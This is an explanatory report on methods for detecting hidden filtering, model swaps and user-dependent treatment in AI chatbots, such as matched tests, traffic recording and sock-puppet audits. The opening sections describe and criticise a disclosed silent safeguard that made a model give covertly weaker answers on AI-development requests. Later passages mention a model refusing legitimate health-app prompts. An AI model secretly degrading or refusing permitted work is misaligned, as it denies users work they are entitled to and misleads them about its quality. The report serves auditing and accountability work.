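The company disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. It has since replaced that paragraph, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. The safeguard applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, it let Fable itself answer, but less effectively, and would "not be visible to the user".

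Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adding patterns of numbers to its internal activity as it writes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights instead of all of them. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be.

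Some press coverage confused a weakened model with a different one. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the silent safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, although the original card specifically ruled that out. The difference matters to testers because a model weakened in this way might still give its usual answers about boiling points.

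Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the most willing to ignore those terms.

Those reasons explain why Anthropic restricted the work, but not why it hid the restriction. Anthropic explained the secrecy two days after the launch, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

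This is a real advantage, but it would have harmed users. People who see that a request was wrongly blocked can complain or use another product, but if they get a subtly worse answer instead, they may build on it without knowing there is a mistake to report. Outsiders would also have found it almost impossible to check the company's claim of very few false positives.

The protests began within hours of the release, and Goldman reported that they came from both AI safety experts and critics of the company. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, which would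 increase its power.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but switched to the visible handover to Opus that it already used for cybersecurity and biology. It warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

The public learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's disclosure, not from outside testing. Outsiders had only about a day to test it before the reversal, so this doesn't show that testing would have failed. Early prototypes might have been easy to notice. According to Anthropic's revised card, they caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company treated as a possible sign of distress in the model. But without the disclosure, a user who got a poor answer about training infrastructure would have had little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake.

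### Visible fallbacks are easy to count

Outsiders quickly measured how often Fable's visible safeguards triggered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Fable handed over to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the figure was about 35%.

Evaluators could also measure how much the safeguards affected the scores. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable on graduate-level science questions in two ways. Fable got 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The safeguards account for the gap of almost 38 points, which Vals AI could calculate only because the API marked every refusal.

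Visible fallbacks also let outsiders check a company's claims about its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anyone with a saved set of biology questions could compare the number of fallback notices before and after the update. With a silent safeguard, they would have had to measure the quality of every answer.

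### How many tasks it takes to detect a drop in quality

To measure a drop in quality, a tester needs tasks with clear right and wrong results, such as programming problems that come with automatic checks. The tester gives the tasks to the suspect service and to a reference, then compares the pass rates. For two separate groups of tasks, the number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

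Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power. To distinguish a pass rate of 70% from one of 80%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The tester needs about 290 tasks in each group, or 580 in total, to detect a 10-point drop. Distinguishing 75% from 80% requires about 1,090 tasks in each group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

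Testing both services on the same tasks takes fewer tasks than testing them on different ones, because neither can get a harder set. If 15% of tasks pass only on the reference service and 5% pass only on the suspect one, about 155 tasks are enough to detect the difference. Running each task several times helps a little, but the repeat runs don't count as additional independent tasks.

The topic of the test tasks matters even more than their number. Suppose Fable's silent safeguard had cut the pass rate on affected requests from 80% to 40%. Since it affected only 0.03% of traffic, the pass rate on a random sample of requests would have fallen by 0.012 percentage points, which would take about 170 million tasks in each group to detect. A tester who already suspected that the safeguard targeted AI development, and used only tasks that triggered it, would need about 20 in each group by the same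 formula, or perhaps 30 to be safe. A general benchmark is therefore almost useless for finding a narrow filter, but a user's specific complaint can narrow the topic enough to test with a few dozen tasks.

The tester also needs a reference known not to be weakened, which is harder to get. For Fable, the obvious choice was Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights with some safeguards removed, but only a small group of vetted partners could use it. Comparing Fable's scores on AI development with its scores on other programming wouldn't show whether it had been weakened, because the model might just be worse at AI development.

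A tester without a reference can compare the answers to two prompts that request the same task for different purposes. For example, one prompt could ask for code that spreads a calculation across 1,000 chips to train a language model, and the other could ask for the same code for a weather simulation. If the code from the first prompt consistently fails more of the same automatic checks, the stated purpose is probably affecting the answer. This test would miss a filter that responds to the code itself, because both prompts would trigger it.

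When users complain that a service has got worse over time, the best check is to compare its current answers with ones saved before the change. Few users have saved any, and a drop in quality may still come from a fault rather than a filter, as it did with Claude Code.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In July 2023, many users were complaining that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become less capable. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to confirm it. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programming answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Gao and colleagues cite the paper in their warning that models may change without notice.

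Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always guessing "prime" and 0% by always guessing "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had never been good at the task and had mostly switched from one guess to the other.

The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code so that it would display properly in a chat window. The researchers ran each answer without removing the marks, so even correct code produced errors.

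The critics were clearly right about the code, but the question about primes was less settled. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and still reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is about chance. They attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. The model might still have had the ability, but a user who sent the same prompt got a worse answer.

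A tester can avoid the original study's mistakes by including questions with different correct answers, removing formatting from code before running it, and trying more than one wording. If the score recovers with a new wording, the model still has the ability, but this doesn't rule out hidden filtering. Fable's safeguard was meant to make a capable model less useful on one subject, so the ability could have been intact while users still got worse answers. To show that a company is filtering a topic, a tester needs evidence that quality falls more on that topic than on matched tasks, whether or not a different prompt would improve the answers.

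## Looking inside the app: network traffic, stored word lists and settings

The tests for model swaps try to infer which model wrote an answer from the answer itself. Sometimes the server's reply includes the model's name in a field that the app never displays. Recording an app's traffic and stored files, known as app instrumentation, can settle with one line of data a question that would otherwise take hundreds of prompts, but it is easy to conclude more from a label or file than it supports.

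The method comes largely from research on Asian chat apps. In 2013, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reverse-engineered the messaging app LINE and found that it downloaded a list of banned words for users registered in China. WeChat filtered messages on its servers, so the app contained no list to read. The researchers instead sent messages between accounts and recorded which ones arrived. Chatbots can filter in the app or on a server, so a tester may need both approaches.

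### What a recording can show

Every major browser has developer tools that list the requests a web page sends and the replies it gets. For a phone app, testers usually pass the traffic through a computer that records it. They may also read the app's logs, stored files and code, although this can breach the app's terms or local law.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Senator A and something goes wrong. A recording can narrow down where it happened:

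| What the recording shows | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No request leaves the phone | The app stopped the message | Whether a rule or a bug stopped it |
| The request leaves, and the server returns an error but no answer | Something on the server stopped it | Whether that was a filter or an overload |
| Part of an answer arrives, followed by an instruction to remove it | An output filter blocked the answer | What in the answer triggered the filter |
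| An answer arrives with another model's name attached | The product switched models | Why it switched, and whether the answer is worse |
| An ordinary answer arrives | The app itself did not block anything | Whatever happened on the server beforehand |

Anyone can check the first row by putting the phone in airplane mode. If the same warning still appears, the phone must have produced it. If a connection error appears instead, the test is inconclusive, because the app may look for a connection before it checks the text.

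Recorded network traffic can show that a message left the phone, but that alone is not evidence of filtering. CyberScoop (2025) reports that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, sent the content of dictated messages to Apple's servers even when the task didn't require it. Magid (2025) noted in *AppleStorm*, the slides from that research, that users could block the traffic to one of those servers without losing any functions. The recordings did not show what Apple did with the text.

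Stored settings can explain why two phones that look identical behave differently. *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024) lists some of the settings on an iPhone, including its region code and whether it can run generative models on the device. Another setting, named "green-tea", records whether the phone is a Chinese-market model. An outsider could hardly have guessed that from the name. A setting with "safety" in its name could also mislead, because it might control a help page or a feature that the company abandoned.

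Testers should record the network traffic for a control prompt as well as the suspect one. If replies about Senator A and a cake recipe both include a field called "moderation", the field probably shows only that the product checks every message. Testers should also remove any login details from the recordings before sharing them.

### The ChatGPT safety router

In September 2025, many paying ChatGPT users complained that it was secretly giving them a different model from the one they had chosen. On 27 September, a user on X published data from ChatGPT's traffic that seemed to confirm this. The next day, Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and put the raw data online (*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, 2025).

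The three most important fields in the data recorded that an "autoswitcher" was enabled, that it had won a "race", presumably against some other way of choosing the model, and which model had answered. In the rerouted exchanges, the model field read "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented.

Such data is as easy to edit as a screenshot, but other users found the same label, and OpenAI then confirmed the practice. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI had started testing the safety router. For each message, the router could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive subjects.

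Together, the labels and the statement show that ChatGPT switched models in the middle of conversations. They are much better evidence than users' impressions that the tone had changed. Without the statement, the label "gpt-5-chat-safety" could have meant the same model with a new name or extra instructions.

Lex also claimed to have found the rule that triggered the switch. OpenAI had written on 2 September that the system was for moments of "acute distress". Lex argued that it responded to any message with emotional or personal content, including simple affection and questions about the chatbot's persona, which the user had named Nexus. One message Lex gave as an example told Nexus that something was "a welcome one" and showed no sign of distress.

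That message is a good counterexample to the idea that the router acted only on acute distress, at least if the router judged each message by its own words, but it doesn't establish what the rule was. Lex looked for what the rerouted messages had in common, but a shared feature is informative only if it is rarer among the other messages. If 20 of the 48 messages went to the safety model and all 20 mentioned Nexus, the name would look like the trigger, but it wouldn't explain the rerouting if the other 28 mentioned Nexus too.

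The best evidence for Lex's rule is a pair of similar requests. ChatGPT's usual model handled the message "Distil that last reply for me," while the safety model handled "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex called this a direct A/B test, but the second message adds praise and a name and rewords the request. Lex doesn't report whether the same conversation came before both messages, and earlier messages could have affected the router. With only one example of each, the difference could also be due to chance.

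A better test would separate the praise from the name:

| | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Without praise** | "Distil that last reply for me." | "Nexus, distil that last reply for me." |
| **With praise** | "That's amazing. Distil that last reply for me." | "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil that last reply for me." |

The tester would send each version five times, always in a new chat that began with the same earlier messages, and check the reply for which model answered. Suppose the router switched models for ten of the 20 messages. If the name made no difference, the chance that those would be exactly the ten messages containing it is 1 in 184,756. No human or AI judge would have to score the answers, which removes one of the main sources of error in a differential test.

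Even a perfect result would apply only to that account and that conversation. A user who has spent weeks talking to a persona may have saved memories and custom instructions that also affect the router. The tester would need to repeat the test on other accounts and with other names before claiming a general rule.

Lex went further still and wrote that the switch degraded the experience. The field shows which model answered, not how well it answered.

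It is also debatable how hidden the router was, but the fairest description is that OpenAI disclosed it in general terms without telling users when it affected their messages. By Lex's own account, OpenAI had announced a safety routing system weeks earlier, so "previously undisclosed" is too strong. But The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch, and Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, added that they could not turn the system off. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, though this helps only users who already suspect a switch.

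The Decoder mentioned a second label, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to appear when a prompt might be asking for something illegal. The prompts users shared make this a reasonable guess, but the evidence is weaker because Turley didn't mention the label in his statement.

### GitHub Copilot's list of banned words

Testers can learn much more from a word list stored in an app than from a label in a server's reply, which describes only one message. The list can include words that no tester would have thought to try.

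GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, is a different product from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that GitHub Copilot came with a list of 1,170 banned words. GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a code calculated from the word that does not reveal it. That August, he wrote a program to decode the hashes, which he published in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021). Different words can occasionally produce the same hash, so an odd-looking entry in a decoded list may be a wrong guess.

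According to NYU's *Banned*, the list prevented Copilot from responding to offensive terms or producing them. It also contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Someone who knew only that Copilot stopped working at "Palestine" might have accused GitHub of taking a side. The full list makes such bias much less likely, because it also blocks "Israel".

Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were included to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users. The mix of words fits this explanation, but the list alone can't prove it.

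The list can't show how the product behaves either. In the archived GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender*, programmers complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files containing words such as "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where a customer's age and gender are routine data. The person who started the discussion blamed a hardcoded list of banned words and said the behaviour was undocumented.

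A hidden list is a plausible explanation, and a programmer could test it in a few minutes. They would take a file in which Copilot had stopped making suggestions, rename the variable "gender" to "category", and check whether the suggestions returned. They would then change the name back and repeat the test. If the suggestions stopped only when the variable was called "gender", the word would almost certainly be the trigger. This wouldn't prove that the list from 2021 was responsible, since GitHub could have added a separate filter on its servers.

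### Apple's safety files and error messages

Apple runs some of its AI models on the phone or computer itself, so some of the filtering must happen there too. Willison (2024) commented on instructions that people had found among Apple's files, including one telling the model not to "hallucinate" and what looked like a safety filter for images. In 2025, a developer published decrypted copies of the safety files that accompany Apple's models. These files contained rules for rejecting, removing or replacing particular words and phrases.

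A rule that rejects a phrase produces an obvious failure, but one that removes or replaces a phrase could change a sentence without the user noticing. A tester who counted only refusals would miss these changes. The files don't show how often any rule affects a real request.

Apple's software also labels some failures for developers. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple employee explained that error code 2 meant a "guardrail violation", which means the system had flagged the prompt because it might contain sensitive or unsafe content. This seems to give testers what they need, a message from the company's own software that a filter has acted.

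The label isn't reliable. Azish's developer guide *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models*, updated in June 2026, warns that the same error can appear when a prompt is harmless but the phone has the wrong language settings or hasn't properly installed the model's files. A tester who got the error for a question about a politician could mistake a failed download for political censorship. A control prompt would catch this, because a harmless question would probably fail too.

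The model can refuse a prompt even when the label is absent. In another forum thread, *Foundation Models*, developers described a health app whose legitimate prompts the model refused on a test version of iOS 27, without a guardrail error. The refusals apparently came from the model itself. A developer building a journaling app replied that the same code worked normally on iOS 26 devices. That comparison suggests the new system version caused the refusals, but it can't show whether Apple intended the change.

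### The list on Xiaomi's phones

Finding a filter in a product doesn't show that the filter is doing anything. This was the central issue in a dispute over phones made by the Chinese company Xiaomi. The phones' software was not an AI product, but the same problem arises with any list found inside a chatbot app.

In September 2021, Lithuania's deputy defence minister advised people not to buy Chinese phones and to get rid of the ones they had. Part of the evidence was *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021), a report by the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency found that seven apps preinstalled on Xiaomi's Mi 10T 5G, including the music player and the web browser, downloaded a file called MiAdBlacklistConfig from a server in Singapore.

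The file contained 449 entries in Chinese. They included phrases meaning "Free Tibet", "The Voice of America" and "Long live Taiwan's independence", but also "Women's Committee" and the name of a branch of al-Qaeda. The agency concluded that the phone could search incoming content for these terms and block any that contained them.

The evidence that the list existed is strong. The agency found the file on the phone, recorded the apps downloading it and published some of the entries. But the part it printed of the code that used the list supports a much narrower conclusion than the agency drew. The code checks the title and text of an object called "INativeAd". When it finds a match, it writes in the phone's log that the advertisement "is blocked by title word", followed by the word.

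XDA Developers, a website about phone software, argued that the agency had found an advertising filter. Smith (2021), in *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in ‘censorship’ blacklist*, reports that XDA counted 2,210 entries in the list, including "download bollywood song" and some of Xiaomi's own product names. A company might well want to control which advertisements mention its products, but a political censor has no obvious reason to ban "mi mobile phone". An advertising filter could still hide political material, such as an advertisement for a book about Tibet, but it wouldn't affect private messages or ordinary web pages.

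The filter also wasn't active in Lithuania. The agency's report says the browser downloaded the list but did not use it, and that the code switched the function off in the European Union. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence acknowledged this, but stressed that the phones kept downloading new versions of the list and that Xiaomi could turn the filter on remotely at any time.

That concern is reasonable, but any company that updates its phones remotely could add a filter later, even if it has none today. The list shows that someone had already collected the political terms, which would make political filtering easier to start, but it doesn't show that Xiaomi planned to use them for anything except advertising.

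Taiwan's results were potentially more serious, because Taiwan is outside the European Union. The Taipei Times (2022) reports that Taiwan's regulator, the National Communications Commission, tested the model sold there and said the software could stop the phone from connecting to related websites. Xiaomi denied restricting users and said the file managed advertisements in its own apps. The article describes this capability, but not a test in which a particular web page failed to load.

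Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, then spent several months examining the claims. Rinke and Knolle reported for Reuters that the agency found no evidence of censorship functions and nothing that needed further investigation. XDA Developers' *Germany’s security watchdog finds no evidence of censorship on Xiaomi phones* reported this finding and added its own explanation.

The German result makes active censorship on phones sold in Germany less likely, but it is hard to judge how much it rules out. In its brief statement to Reuters, the BSI didn't say which models, regional settings or versions of the list it had tested. The Taiwanese regulator said the terms had disappeared from Xiaomi's servers by the time it announced its results, so a later test might have missed a filter that once worked.

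Lithuania found a list and code that could use it, while Germany found no evidence of censorship. Both findings would be correct if the phones contained an inactive advertising filter, which is probably the best explanation for the European phones.

Showing that the filter blocked anything would have required a direct test. A tester could have set a phone to a region where the function was on and arranged for it to receive two similar advertisements, only one of which contained a listed term. If only that advertisement failed to appear, and the log recorded the block each time, the evidence would have been very strong. The same test with two web pages could have checked the Taiwanese regulator's claim. This kind of test is much easier with a chatbot, because the tester can send it a listed word and a similar unlisted one.

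### Why a clean recording proves little

Most of a chatbot's filtering probably happens on servers, where outsiders can't record anything. If a server adds an instruction to avoid a subject, the app may receive an ordinary answer from the advertised model. The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was designed to leave the same model answering, so a field naming the model would probably have looked normal. A recording with no sign of a filter therefore rules out filtering by the app, but is very weak evidence against filtering elsewhere.

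Encryption can also prevent testers from reading what they record. The Lithuanian investigators could see the phone send a text message during registration for Xiaomi's cloud service, but they couldn't read it. They could only partly decode the data that the browser sent to Google's analytics service, but that was enough to see the addresses of websites the user had opened.

Some apps use certificate pinning, which makes them refuse to connect to any server that doesn't present a particular digital certificate. This protects users from eavesdroppers, but it also blocks the usual tools for recording traffic. Magid listed pinning among the obstacles to transparency in AI products. A tester may still be able to see when the app sends data, how much and to which server. These details can show whether a message left the phone, but not which model answered it.

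The data testers manage to read may soon be out of date. Xiaomi's list changed on a server without requiring a phone update, and an app update can remove a list or rename a field. Investigators can also find different lists if they examine different regions or versions, which might explain why Lithuania counted 449 entries and XDA counted 2,210.

Investigators should keep the original file or recording, not just a screenshot of the relevant line, and save the installed version of the app if they can. If the company later removes a word list, another researcher can still examine the saved version and check whether its code used the list.

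## Sock-puppet audits: testing whether treatment depends on the user

Some users complain that a product treats them differently because of who they are. Suppose a conservative user says a chatbot gives her vaguer answers about gun laws than her liberal brother gets. Sending matched prompts from her account can't test this, and recording the app's traffic probably won't either, because any difference in treatment would be applied on the server. Comparing her account with her brother's isn't much better, since the two also differ in age, subscription and years of saved chats.

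In a sock-puppet audit, the tester compares accounts they create and control, rather than those of two real people. The accounts are identical except for one trait. This takes far more work than testing from one account, so it is worth doing only when the complaint is that a product treats people differently because of their politics, age, region, language or history. The tester should first check whether the company already admits the difference, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's restrictions for teenagers.

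### The twin account

Two identical accounts will sometimes get different answers, so a difference between a conservative account and a liberal one proves little by itself. The standard solution comes from research on search engines. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) extended their 2013 study, published when many people worried that Google showed users only what they wanted to see.

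For each trait, the researchers created one account per value and then duplicated one of them. The gender experiment, for instance, had one male account, two female accounts and one account marked "other". Every account ran the same 120 searches each day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so a difference between the male and female accounts would count as personalisation only if it was larger.

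The researchers also removed as much noise as they could. The accounts searched at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses, and reached the same data centre. They waited 11 minutes between searches because Google let one search affect the next. For example, someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters got results about its shops in Hawaii.

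Hannák and colleagues applied the same idea to 200 real Google users. Whenever one of them searched, two fresh accounts ran the same search. After subtracting the differences between the fresh accounts as noise, the researchers attributed 11.7% of the results to personalisation. On Bing, with 100 users, the figure was 15.8%. Without the second fresh account, they would have counted the noise as personalisation too.

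### Making accounts that differ in one trait

The tester should create all the accounts in the same week, in the same way and on the same plan, and only then assign the traits at random. If the tester made the first ten accounts conservative and the next ten liberal, a staged rollout that started with older accounts could look like political bias.

Age and region are fairly easy to set through the account's birth date and internet connection. Political leaning usually has to come from the account's history, which a script builds by sending a series of messages. The conservative and liberal scripts should match in tone and in the number and length of their messages. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels matched for popularity, then checked each account's recommendations to see whether TikTok had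 learned the intended leaning.

A chatbot tester can do the same check by reading the account's saved memories. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give two ChatGPT accounts opposite political views. ChatGPT saved one account's support for diversity programmes after a single sentence. It had not saved the other account's opposition after 20 messages, and did so only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember. By then the two accounts had very different histories, so any later difference in their answers could have come from the extra messages rather than the political views.

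Test accounts match more closely when an entire history is copied to each one. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave four new TikTok accounts a copy of the viewing history of an account that had watched cooking videos. All four feeds then contained about as much cooking as the original account's feed, and much more than the feeds of three accounts with no history. Chatbot accounts are harder to copy because, even if a script sends the same messages to each one, the replies will vary by chance and the conversations will gradually diverge.

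Once the accounts are ready, the tester sends each one the same prompts in the same order at the same time, starting a new chat for each prompt. The tester usually has to use the app or website rather than the API. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial AI products, automated the websites because the APIs had no long-term memory.

### How much difference counts as evidence

Suppose a tester sends 100 political questions to every account and records whether the chatbot answers or refuses. Pairs of identical accounts get different outcomes on 12% of the questions, while pairs with opposite politics get different outcomes on 15%. Only the 3-percentage-point difference could be evidence that the chatbot's refusals depend on the user's politics.

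The uncertainty of that excess depends mainly on the number of account pairs. Some pairs will differ more than others, perhaps because a rollout reached only one of the two accounts. If the rate varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 6 points, and no account belongs to more than one pair, the results look like this:

| Twin pairs | Contrasted pairs | Excess | 95% confidence interval |
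|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 points | Impossible to calculate from the data |
| 10 | 10 | 3 points | −2.6 to 8.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 3 points | 0.3 to 5.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 points | 1.3 to 4.7 |

With ten pairs of each kind, the true excess could easily be zero. A tester who wrongly treated all 1,000 comparisons of each kind as independent would get a p-value just under 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point excess, the tester needs about 63 pairs of each kind (7.84 × 2 × 6² / 3²), or 252 accounts in total.

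Having twin accounts on only one side can hide even a large effect. If a chatbot refuses half of all political questions from conservatives, at random, and none from liberals, two conservative accounts will get different outcomes on 50% of questions. A conservative and a liberal account will also differ on 50%, so the excess over the conservative twins is zero. Liberal twins never differ, so the average for both sets of twins is 25%, and the contrasted pairs exceed that average by 25 points.

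A convenient design uses groups of four accounts, two with each trait. For each group, the tester calculates the average difference between responses to accounts with different traits, then subtracts the average difference between responses to accounts with the same trait. Each group counts as one independent observation. A positive result shows that the chatbot treats the two sides differently, but not which side it treats worse, so the tester should also compare their refusal rates directly.

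### Tests of chatbots

Many published tests of chatbots lack some of these controls. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders set up accounts on three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen) with their location set to New York. It asked more than 100 questions on about 30 topics, first in simplified Chinese. None of the chatbots gave any information about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as soon as it reached "Liu".

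This is good evidence that setting an account's location to New York doesn't remove the censorship. Without a matching account set to Beijing, though, the test can't show whether location affects how heavily the chatbots censor. Reporters Without Borders did compare languages, and found that English, French and Japanese questions got almost the same results as Chinese ones. It gave no figures, so it could have missed a moderate difference between languages.

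Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared ChatGPT accounts with different political profiles but had no identical twin accounts. One account had memories of Republican views, one had memories of Democratic views, and a third had memory turned off. On the third account, they also entered each set of views as custom instructions, which are standing notes that a user writes for the chatbot. They asked eight questions, such as "What are the 3 biggest problems in the world?", and concluded that ChatGPT tailored its answers to the user's inferred politics.

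Their own similarity measure gives that conclusion only weak support. It divides the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. The two sets of answers for the Republican persona, one from memory and one from custom instructions, scored 0.23 on average. The Republican and Democratic memory accounts scored 0.24, so the two Republican sets were no more alike than answers to opposite personas. The two Democratic sets were somewhat closer, at 0.30, but the Democratic memory account was just as close to the account with no persona (0.31).

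The content of the answers is more persuasive. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked how to improve the world, the Republican custom instructions led to advice about securing borders, and the Democratic ones to advice about universal education and climate change. Both answers came from the same account, so a difference between accounts can't explain the contrast. Differences between the memory accounts are harder to interpret. The Republican account sometimes got short paragraphs where the others got headings and bullet points, but the researchers thought a staged rollout might be the cause.

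Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoided these problems by testing models outside the commercial product. He ran six current OpenAI and Anthropic models in an open-source program that let him control everything they received. Each model answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using the same ten search results, and only a one-sentence memory changed, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." He tested nine kinds of memory and a condition with none, repeating each combination ten times for a total of 3,000 runs.

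Every run with a memory had a matching run without one, in which the search results appeared in the same order. One memory was a placebo about the user keeping a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect, which suggests that the effects seen with other memories came from their content and not just from the presence of a memory.

The Republican memory moved the first three cited sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The Democratic memory had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Memories that the user was a college professor or an estate agent had no significant effect either, so occupation didn't seem to serve as a proxy for politics.

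Models responded very differently to a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With the memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a misleading or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited one.

These results are strong evidence about the six models and five questions tested, but Hagar warns that they may not carry over to commercial products, where memories build up over many conversations. The results do suggest an innocent explanation for some complaints. Two people may get different sources for the same political question because their saved memories differ, even if nobody at the company decided to treat them differently.

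Region and language need separate tests, because people in different countries usually differ in both. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) varied them independently in an AI search tool, with six runs for each combination. When asked in English for accounting software, the tool recommended a different product in Oslo than in Berlin. The API gave an American answer, because it had no information about the user's location. Someone who compared the app in Berlin with the API could have mistaken the difference for a filter in the app.

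### Larger audits of TikTok and X

The largest sock-puppet audits have studied recommender feeds, where researchers have used the method for longer. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks. Each week, in each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts watched up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos and three watched up to 400 Republican-aligned ones. Three more accounts in Georgia skipped this training. All the accounts then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

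The Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than the Democratic accounts did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing party. The pattern appeared in all three states, and differences in likes, views, comments or followers did not explain it. Because the researchers used several accounts for each combination every week, the result doesn't depend on one unusual account.

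The audit is good evidence that TikTok's feed was lopsided, but much weaker evidence that anyone at TikTok intended this. If real Democrats often watched videos attacking their own party, perhaps to argue with them, a recommender that learned from their behaviour could produce the same pattern. The researchers could also classify only videos with English transcripts, which were 23% of the unique videos recommended, though a sample of the others had a similar partisan mix.

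The accounts in that audit differed in what they had watched. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues examined whether X responds to who users appear to be, even when they behave alike. They ran 1,120 X accounts in November 2024. The AI model GPT-4o controlled each account and selected which posts to like and which authors to follow, according to one of 14 written personas.

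Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty were the baseline, and three other groups of 20 each changed one trait, which was the apparent age, gender or location. Since all 80 followed the same persona instructions, a consistent difference between the groups probably came from X's response to the changed trait. The researchers also allowed for data from the same account on different days not being independent.

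On average, the traits made little difference. Of 18 estimated effects, two were significant before correction for multiple testing, and none after. But when the researchers examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change could bring one persona more left-leaning posts and another fewer, and the average hid both effects. Morosini and colleagues call the persona results exploratory because 20 accounts per group is few for so many comparisons. A tester who finds no average difference between older and younger users should therefore be careful about concluding that age never matters.

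### What fake accounts get wrong

Scripted users are poor imitations of real ones. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, then compared the answers with those from the API. When the prompt asked for recommended companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of the answers real users received.

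The researchers also simulated users in several ways. Adding old chat histories to the prompts produced less varied answers than real users got, while adding a written profile of the user tended to produce more varied ones. Some of the difference may come from the apps' system prompts, which the simulated users didn't receive because they went through the API. Even so, a sock puppet with a short scripted history could easily miss a filter that depends on months of conversation.

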